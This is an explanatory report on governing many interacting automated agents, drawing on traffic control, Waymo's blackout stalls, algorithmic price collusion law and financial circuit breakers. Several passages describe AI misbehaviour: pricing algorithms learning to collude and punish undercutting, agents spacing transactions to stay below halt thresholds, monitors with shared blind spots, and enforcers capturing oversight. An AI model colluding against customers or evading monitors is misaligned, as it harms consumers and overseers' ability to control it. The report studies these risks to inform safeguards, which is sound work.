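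At one controlled car every 600 metres, a freeway in heavy traffic, with perhaps 40 cars per kilometre in each lane, would need roughly one controlled car in 24, or 4%. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page, the trial showed that about 5% is enough to smooth the waves, which is close to this estimate but above the share the consortium had planned for. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 trajectories, recorded on the same stretch of road in 2024, to examine the potential savings from smoothing rather than savings achieved by a controlled fleet.

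The open road is harder than a circular track because the right target speed depends on traffic that may be kilometres ahead, and it can't be worked out from the previous lap. Other drivers may also move into the gap that a controlled car leaves in front of it, which creates a new disturbance. In Hayat and colleagues' test, the sensor facing the car ahead lost its signal several times, and without a correction the software could have greatly overestimated the gap.

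Their design handles safety separately from smoothness. At each moment, the software calculates three accelerations: one that approaches the target speed, one that anticipates the car ahead, and one that would still avoid a collision if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. It then uses the lowest of the three. The third is a hard limit of the barrier type, so a mistake in the target speed can spoil the smoothing but can't cause a crash. The proof requires that the car start at a safe distance and that nobody cut in dangerously. The experimenters could ensure both on a ring, but on Interstate 24 they had to rely on other drivers not to cut in dangerously.

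### Ramp meters and the Minnesota shutdown

A controlled car affects other drivers indirectly, by blocking their path. Ramp meters and speed limits apply to all drivers, and ramp meters directly affect density, which determines whether traffic is stable.

Suppose a freeway can carry 2,000 cars an hour while traffic flows smoothly, but only 1,800 once a jam has formed. For one hour 2,100 cars arrive, and after that 1,500 an hour. Without meters, a jam forms, 300 cars are waiting by the end of the first hour, and the queue takes another hour to clear. With meters that admit 2,000 cars an hour, 100 cars are waiting on the ramps after the first hour, and that queue clears in 12 minutes. Drivers lose a total of 300 hours without meters and 60 with them. The meters prevent the jam that would reduce the road's capacity, though they don't remove the excess demand.

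Drivers waiting at a red light on a ramp can't see this benefit, and by 2000 many in Minneapolis and St Paul doubted that it existed. The state legislature ordered the transport department to turn off all of the area's roughly 430 meters for several weeks that autumn. Cambridge Systematics, which evaluated the shutdown for the state, found that freeways carried 9% less traffic without the meters, and 14% less at peak times. Seasonally adjusted crashes in peak periods rose by 26%, and travel times became almost twice as unpredictable.

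This is unusually good evidence for an external rule. The meters went off because of a political decision, not because traffic was bad that day. This avoids the problem with the five-second futures pause of 2010, which the plunge itself triggered. However, the comparison covers only two periods in one city, and a few weeks may be too short for people to change when they travel or where they live.

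The state turned the meters back on with a new limit on waits of about four minutes on ordinary ramps, even though longer waits might sometimes keep the freeway flowing better. Metering helps drivers already on the freeway at the expense of those trying to join it, and the public evidently would not accept the best rule for total travel time.

### Speed limits set by learning software

Variable speed limits, shown on electronic signs, slow drivers before they reach a jam. Fewer cars then arrive at the back of it each minute, and they brake less sharply. Stern and colleagues point out that both these signs and ramp meters rely on expensive equipment at fixed places, so they can control traffic only at widely spaced points.

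AI agents choose the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe training the agents by trial and error in a traffic simulator and then using them on the road with 67 controllers. By April 2024 the system had made about 10 million decisions, affecting 8 million trips.

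Here the agents make rules that people have to follow, but the agents are also under external rules. Before a controller chooses, a filter removes every option that the state's transport department doesn't allow. For example, if the limits on consecutive signs could not differ by more than 10 miles per hour, the filter would remove any option with a larger difference. Further fixed checks, which Zhang and colleagues call safety guards, can override the choice afterwards.

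The learned policy was in control up to 98% of the time without the guards intervening, which is an encouraging sign that training in a simulator can carry over to a real road. The figure shows little about how safe the policy would be alone, because the filter had already removed the worst options. It also doesn't measure how many drivers obeyed the signs.

On a wide road, the effect of a speed limit depends heavily on how many drivers obey it. In a single lane, one driver who keeps to the limit slows everyone behind, but on four lanes the others can pass. If 10% of drivers obey, distributed at random, the chance that all four lanes have an obedient driver among their next ten cars is only 18%. At 30% compliance, it is 89%. A posted limit might therefore have almost no effect at one level of compliance and a large effect at a somewhat higher one. Some countries use cameras to enforce variable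 limits and penalize drivers who break them. Without penalties, the limits would be close to advice.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

The drivers in these examples all make their own decisions. A fleet of driverless taxis, such as Waymo's in San Francisco, is closer to the case of many AI agents running on one model. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark.

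Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions for a reply.

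The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March 2026, reported that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. and stopped 1,593 times, and that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The count of stops includes only those of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

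Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose a check takes one minute and each car needs one after every five minutes of driving. Each car then occupies an assistant for one minute in six, so 70 assistants can serve 420 cars with hardly any queue. If the fleet roughly doubles to 800 cars, the assistants still complete only 70 checks a minute, so each car gets one every 11.4 minutes. Each stop then lasts more than six minutes instead of one, and the stopped cars block the road for everybody else.

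SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

As with the daily risk checks in Kohli's simulated market, the rule was sensible for one car. It caused a collective failure because every car followed it, the power cut triggered it across the area, and all the requests went to the same 70 people. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so one car tested at one dark signal would very likely have passed. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes the failure to operational management rather than the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). That seems mostly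 right, though the number of staff mattered because the software sent them requests.

Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over. Afterwards it gave them more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also trained more hotline staff and began to sort problems by urgency. But at the hearing, its representatives would not say how many remote operators it had per car or when it would have more capacity. The cars will send fewer requests at the next power cut, which will shorten the queue, but they will still share the same bottleneck if something else makes hundreds of them request help at once.

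### What California changed, and what happened next

California adopted new rules in April 2026, partly to carry out a law passed before the power cut. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare a zone closed to driverless cars, and companies must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes. Companies must also report when their cars become immobile. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) explains that since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and that the company has 72 hours to respond.

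The two-minute rule is a sanction, not a hard limit. A car that is stuck until someone answers its request can't leave a zone however large the penalty, so the rule works only if it leads companies to prepare beforehand. The new rules also let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) address the cause more directly by restricting a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. In the example above, a cap of 420 cars would have prevented the queue, but to set it the regulator would need the staffing figures that Waymo declined to give the city.

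Waymo's cars have since had problems for other reasons. Dozens were stranded in heavy San Francisco traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, California's DMV barred the company from all the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones despite earlier corrections, and that three had entered the same closure on Highway 101. A week after the ban took effect, the company paused its San Francisco service because cars were stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

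It is too early to judge the new rules from these cases, which had different triggers. But they suggest that a company can fix its response to one kind of event and still be unprepared for the next, and that cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

The cars may still be safe on an ordinary day. Waymo told the hearing that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do. A regulator who looked only at crashes per mile would see a large improvement and miss the risk to ambulances during a blackout.

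### Which features of roads AI agents lack

Physical limits on road traffic give regulators time to respond. A jam that travels backwards at 20 km/h takes six minutes to reach a sign two kilometres away, which is long enough to change the sign. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a wave of selling was over in four minutes. The number of cars on a road also can't multiply in seconds, as the number of agents can.

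A platform could imitate a ramp meter by limiting how many orders or requests it admits per second. The limit would have to apply to the total, since an owner could get around a limit per agent by running more agents. Ramp meters also work because the ramp is the only way onto the freeway. Agents can switch platforms far more easily than drivers can take side streets, so a meter on one platform might just move the traffic to another.

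Vehicles are also visible. Interstate 24 has a 4.2-mile stretch where 276 cameras track every car, and any police officer can read a number plate. The operator of an online marketplace can see an order but may not know who is behind it. The identifiers that Tomašev and colleagues propose would serve as number plates, and platforms could refuse agents without one. But number plates alone would not have warned San Francisco how the power cut would affect Waymo's cars. It would have been more useful to know that 800 cars shared one set of rules and one group of assistants. The equivalent for AI agents would be a register of which ones depend on the same model, risk rule or support service. This seems feasible, though companies may call such facts trade secrets, as Waymo at first did with its count of stoppages.

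Licensing gives a road regulator its power to act. California could ban Waymo from freeways because the company needs a permit. A new applicant for ordinary cars has to complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before commercial service. Similar permits are possible wherever an AI agent needs an account with a broker, bank or marketplace, but they would be much harder to impose on someone running a freely available model on their own computer. A permit for AI agents should also require testing many of them together, for example by cutting off a service they all use.

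Slow adaptation may be the hardest feature of road traffic to reproduce among AI agents. Shutting off Minnesota's ramp meters for several weeks could show their effect because drivers behaved much the same from day to day. Learning agents might change during such a trial, and its results would then no longer apply to them. A regulator could require notice before major updates, or make companies introduce them to a few agents at a time. That would slow the changes designers make, but not what agents learn from their own experience. Even roads are losing this advantage, because Waymo can change how its entire fleet drives with one update.

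The success of the single controlled car is probably the traffic result that applies least to other systems. On a ring road, every driver follows the car ahead, so one steady car controls the speed of all those behind it. Traders in a market all react to the same price at once, so none of them can lead the rest in this way. A trader who wants to steady the price has to buy what the others are selling, which takes money in proportion to their sales.

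Drivers also gain nothing from a stop-and-go wave, and the worst they do to a car that is smoothing traffic is take the gap in front of it. Traders, however, can profit from price swings. If they knew that a stabilising program always bought after a 2% fall, some would push the price down 2% to buy just before the program did.

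## Laws in force, official plans and the reach of regulators

A firm can let software set its prices without a permit, whereas Waymo needs one to run its cars. The law deals with pricing algorithms only once they are in use, mostly through rules against price-fixing that legislators wrote with people in mind.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Much of the concern goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). In their simulation, two firms sold similar products and left their prices to Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and could see what both firms had charged in the previous period. The algorithms could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude. Calvano and colleagues scored the outcome as

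(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 if the firms together earn what a monopolist would. The algorithms typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

The researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period to find out what kept prices up. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable. Tomašev and colleagues cite this result as a reason to build defences against unspoken collusion into any market for AI agents.

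The result has limits. With typical settings, learning took about 850,000 periods, or 19 months at one price change a minute. The score fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Other learning methods, such as multiplicative weights, have brought prices down to the competitive level in similar markets, so whether independent learners collude depends on how they learn. Language models probably need much less practice, judging by how early the enforcement software intervened when they ran the two-firm market.

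Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. In the 2020 version of the paper, adoption raised profit margins by about 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it.

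If the software had simply been better at setting prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. The delay also suggests that the software was learning. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether two algorithms had learned to punish each other or a shared supplier had steered both stations, a distinction that matters a great deal in law.

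### Why independent learning escapes a ban on agreements

The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law similarly prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". A firm that sees its rival's price and independently decides to match it breaks neither law. Two Q-learning algorithms that set prices for competing firms do much the same thing thousands of times. They leave no messages for an investigator to find, and the firms may not know that their algorithms are colluding.

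Courts have good reason to require an agreement. A judge can order firms to stop talking to each other, but can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices, because responding to a rival is a normal part of competition. A law against high prices themselves would need a test of whether prices are too high given the seller's costs. Regret audits are one attempt at such a test, but neither the federal rule nor the recent state laws on pricing algorithms use them.

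Under federal law, whether competitors can use the same pricing software depends a lot on where the software gets its data. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a case about hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the court held that this did not amount to an agreement, because the software did not share one hotel's confidential data with another. The court added that the answer might change if the software did.

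### The RealPage settlements

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, as Newsday reported, but it would have to change its product:

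- The software could no longer use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage could train its models on such data only once the data were at least 12 months old.
- The models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage would have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor would check that it complied.

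The 12-month delay could weaken collusion because landlords have to notice who has undercut before they can punish them. Suppose each landlord earns 10 a month when rents are high and 6 under competition, and one who undercuts earns 15 until the others notice. If they notice after a month, the undercutter gains 5 and then loses 4 in each month of retaliation, so two months of retaliation more than cancel the gain. If they notice after a year, the gain is 60, and retaliation would have to last 15 months to cancel it.

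The limits on data apply only to confidential information, but landlords advertise their rents, so software that reads the listings could still spot a landlord who undercuts the others within days. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked how the settlement would prevent coordination if RealPage could still recommend rents above the market level. It also cited the Justice Department's allegation that the recommendations push up rents even when landlords don't accept them.

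Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million. The settlements don't decide whether using the software amounts to an agreement. Some states have continued with their own claims, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they asked a court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made those claims moot.

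### What California and New York added

California's law on pricing algorithms, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data, including public data, to influence a price or other commercial term. The law bans such an algorithm when it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or when someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendations (Counsel Stack, *California § 16729*, 2025).

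The law does not affect a firm that develops its own pricing tool, according to the legislature's analysis, quoted by Paul, Weiss. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues would therefore remain legal if each firm had built its own. Two firms that rent the same language model and show it each other's prices might count as sharing an algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

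The law may do more to help plaintiffs obtain evidence than to widen the ban. Under the federal standard, a complaint has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which is difficult for a customer who has never seen the software. In California a plausible claim of conspiracy is now enough, so more plaintiffs will reach the stage where they can demand the defendant's records. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that consumers in the state sued petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP in June 2026 over an AI pricing tool.

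A companion law, SB 763, raised the penalties. A court can fine a convicted corporation up to $6 million, or up to twice either its gain or its victims' loss if that is higher. Under the deterrence condition used earlier, a fine of twice the gain deters collusion only if the state convicts at least half of offenders. Injured customers can also sue for three times their losses. If their losses equal the firm's gain, the fine and damages together come to five times the gain, and successful cases against one offender in five would be enough. These penalties can deter only a firm that knows what its algorithm is doing.

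New York's law is narrower because it covers only rents, but it deals more directly with the problem of proving an agreement. The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025) defines software as performing a "coordinating function" if it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations, the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, even without proof that the landlords agreed to anything.

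Read literally, the provision could even cover a landlord's own program that gathers rivals' advertised rents, because the text doesn't require the data to be confidential. But a court might decide that collecting data "from" owners means the owners supply it.

The provision has no effect for now, because a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked it on 29 September 2026 after RealPage sued. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the judge regarded software recommendations as commercial speech. A law that restricts such speech must fit its purpose reasonably well, and she thought RealPage was likely to show that this one didn't. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found the company only "marginally" likely to win. New York's attorney general has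 asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach two firms whose own algorithms learn to collude? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | In force | No, unless the firms agreed |
| California's AB 325 | In force | No, because each firm uses its own tool |
| New York's ban on helping landlords agree not to compete | Outside the injunction | Probably not |
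| New York's ban on following coordinated recommendations | Blocked | Possibly, but only for rents |

The court has thus blocked the provision most likely to cover independent learning. The ruling may matter less for agents that set prices themselves, since it concerns advice to landlords. But New York's provision also refers to recommendations, so the state might need different wording to cover those agents.

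### Financial rules in force and ideas under study

In finance, the rules in force do not treat AI separately. Trading halts, brokers' order checks and the EU's required kill functionality apply to AI agents as they do to anyone else who trades in the relevant way. Most measures aimed specifically at AI agents are still ideas.

The clearest official statement of such an idea comes from the Bank of England. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) suggested exploring guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

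A switch that responds to faults might miss the most likely kind of crash. No agent malfunctioned in Kohli's simulation, and each of Wang and Saxena's agents behaved as its model normally does. To catch such a crash, the trigger would have to depend on what happens to the market. If the switch stopped only AI agents, as the freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation did, the authorities would also need to know which orders came from AI agents. A broker that runs the agents knows this, but an exchange may not.

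Breeden argued that having a person approve every action is probably unrealistic, and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and the dynamics between them. It also warns that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. Weistroffer (2026) studied the subject at the European Central Bank in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, also in November. This work, like Jonathan Hall's warning about collusion and volatility, creates no duty for a trading firm, though it may shape later rules.

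Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has warned about deposit runs, which trading halts do not prevent. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank used phones and online banking to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. Agents that check every bank's condition and move their owners' cash automatically could withdraw money faster and at night.

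Halting withdrawals is an awkward remedy for a bank run, because customers run for fear of losing access to their money and a halt takes that access away. Deposit insurance works better because an agent with an insured balance has little reason to withdraw it when the bank might fail, though it may still move the money for a better interest rate. In the US, insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit.

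### Who can observe agents and who can stop them

Banks and exchanges at least have supervisors, but many AI agents will work where no authority supervises them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

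| Setting | Who can observe | Who can halt | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One governing organisation | The organisation sees every agent | The organisation can stop them all | Waymo's fleet |
| Shared rules | Each member sees its own agents, and the operator sees what passes between them | The operator can stop activity on its platform | A stock exchange |
| Open environment | Nobody sees the whole | Each party can stop only its own part | Personal agents dealing with strangers' agents on the internet |

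An organisation that controls every agent can still have failures, but it can fix them more easily. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the company makes its agents use a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent finds the field empty and asks. A single organisation can impose such a form, but under shared rules the members have to agree on it, and in an open environment no one can require it.

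A system can move from one setting to another without its owner noticing. A company may govern every agent in its customer service system, but it no longer controls them all once a customer sends her own agent to make a complaint. Companies that spoke to Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 rarely connected agents across parts of their business. Most used agents either for internal work that staff could check or for narrow tasks with customers. Consumers were already using agents that acted more independently, and no risk department had to approve them.

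The measures in *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, mostly assume the second setting. The agents trade inside a controlled market run by an operator, with monitored channels to the internet and the real economy. Every agent, including any created by another agent, has to register in a central directory before it enters, so the operator can apply a limit to all of one owner's agents together.

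Their halts come in tiers. If the operator's software detects a sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking an unusually large share of computing power, it can first raise fees or limit requests from the agents involved. If that fails, it can pause all non-essential activity. The market resumes full operation once somebody has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

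Slowing agents down can help even if it doesn't change what they do. Suppose their reactions make a disturbance 10% larger in each round, and the operator's figures are ten seconds old. If agents act every second, the disturbance grows by a factor of 2.6 before the operator sees it, compared with 1.1 if they act every ten seconds.

The operator would also have to monitor the agents as a population, because a harmful pattern may not be visible in any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for payments that travel in a circle, or for supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) similarly proposes that financial regulators run their own software agents, which would receive anonymised data from many firms and look for destabilising patterns that no single firm could see. Anonymity protects the firms' business secrets,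 but a regulator who finds a dangerous pattern needs a way to learn whose agents to stop.

No one controls every agent in an open environment. A website can block a visitor, a bank can freeze an account, and a company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer. But none of them can stop an agent that runs a freely available model on its owner's computer and deals with other agents through ordinary internet traffic. Reid and colleagues think that governance here has to come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily and public infrastructure that supports those standards. Until these exist, they advise distrusting unknown agents and checking every interaction.

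### Separately compliant systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and imposes stricter oversight on riskier ones, as Kurshan and colleagues note. Its duties fall on the companies that provide or use each system.

The Act requires a high-risk system's documentation to describe how the system can interact with other AI systems, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors that such interactions cause. Once the system is on the market, its provider must keep monitoring it and, "where relevant", analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. An authority can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

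But all these duties address interactions from the perspective of a single system. Suppose two companies' agents each pass every check and then drive each other into a harmful cycle. Each company has to analyse what its own agent did, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test the two together or combine their records. To intervene, an authority would have to act on one system or the other, although neither is at fault alone. If a million advisers all sold on the same day, the authority would find it hard to decide which to act on first.

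Many commercial agents also fall outside the strictest category. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and safety components in road traffic management, but not share trading or retail pricing. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models may be more useful against model monoculture. Providers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act links partly to a model's reach. A provider whose model runs thousands of agents is well placed to study how they behave together, but it wouldn't see how they interact with agents running on a competitor's model.

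### Thresholds, essential services and central control

Any automatic halt needs a threshold, and there may be no good one. Suppose software counts the messages agents send each minute, and the counts normally follow a bell curve. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off falsely about twice a day. An alarm set at five would do so about once every six and a half years, but agents could do a lot of damage without reaching that level. Real activity has more extreme bursts than a bell curve, so the actual trade-off is probably worse.

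Tiered halts partly answer this objection. A regulator can raise fees slightly at a low threshold, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and impose a full pause only at a high one. Learning agents may also stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions, so Tomašev and colleagues want triggers that are secret and change. Since honest users need to plan for a pause, a tolerable compromise might be to publish a range and choose the exact trigger at random within it.

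A halt can also harm services that people depend on. Waymo's cars stopped as a precaution and blocked an ambulance. The plan to pause only "non-essential" activity requires sorting agents beforehand, which is difficult when one agent orders both printer paper and medicine. Even a short pause leaves a backlog. If agents send 1,000 requests a second and keep them queued during a ten-minute halt, 600,000 are waiting when it ends. If new requests keep arriving at the same rate, a service that can handle 1,200 a second needs another 50 minutes to catch up.

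The best reply is to prepare a substitute before switching anything off. Breeden, discussing cyberattacks, asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine arranged for its banks in 2022, and whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems. The same arrangements would make it safer to halt a faulty group of agents. They cost money every year and may never be needed, so firms are unlikely to put enough of them in place unless a regulator requires it.

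Whoever controls the directory, the monitoring and the off switch can also use them to shut out competitors, and an attacker who breaks in can disable the defences or turn them against the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their design needs some central enforcement and that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture it. This happened on a small scale in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, where the organisation that ran the enforcement software cheated.

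Kurshan and colleagues propose dividing oversight among software beside each model, controls at each firm, regulators' agents and independent auditors, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not control the rest. This helps only to the extent that the parts fail separately. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of breaches get past both, but if the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% do. Monitors built on language models may well share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A monitor that applies simple fixed rules would probably add more protection than a second language model.

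Dividing control also makes it harder to act quickly. A sensible arrangement might let any one overseer order a brief pause but require several to agree on a long one. That would limit the damage a captured overseer could do, although that overseer could still order repeated brief pauses.

Voluntary schemes avoid concentrating power, but they leave gaps. Safety checks take computing time, so an agent that runs them is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. If customers can't tell the difference, they will choose the cheaper agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let a careful agent charge more, and insurers that would refuse cover to agents without adequate controls. Both require someone to measure the risk, which they admit is often difficult. They also call for common international standards, because an owner could move to a country that requires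 neither certificates nor insurance.

Gaps in a scheme's coverage matter more for some harms than for others. A single agent outside the scheme might be enough to carry out a cyberattack, but a scheme to limit selling in a crash would still be valuable with gaps. In the earlier example, where each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01%, 10,000 agents with one unit each could push the price to zero. If 90% of them joined a scheme that stopped them selling in a crash, the others could lower it by only 10%. However, only the agents outside the scheme could sell before prices fell further, so members would have good reason to leave as soon as they expected a crash.
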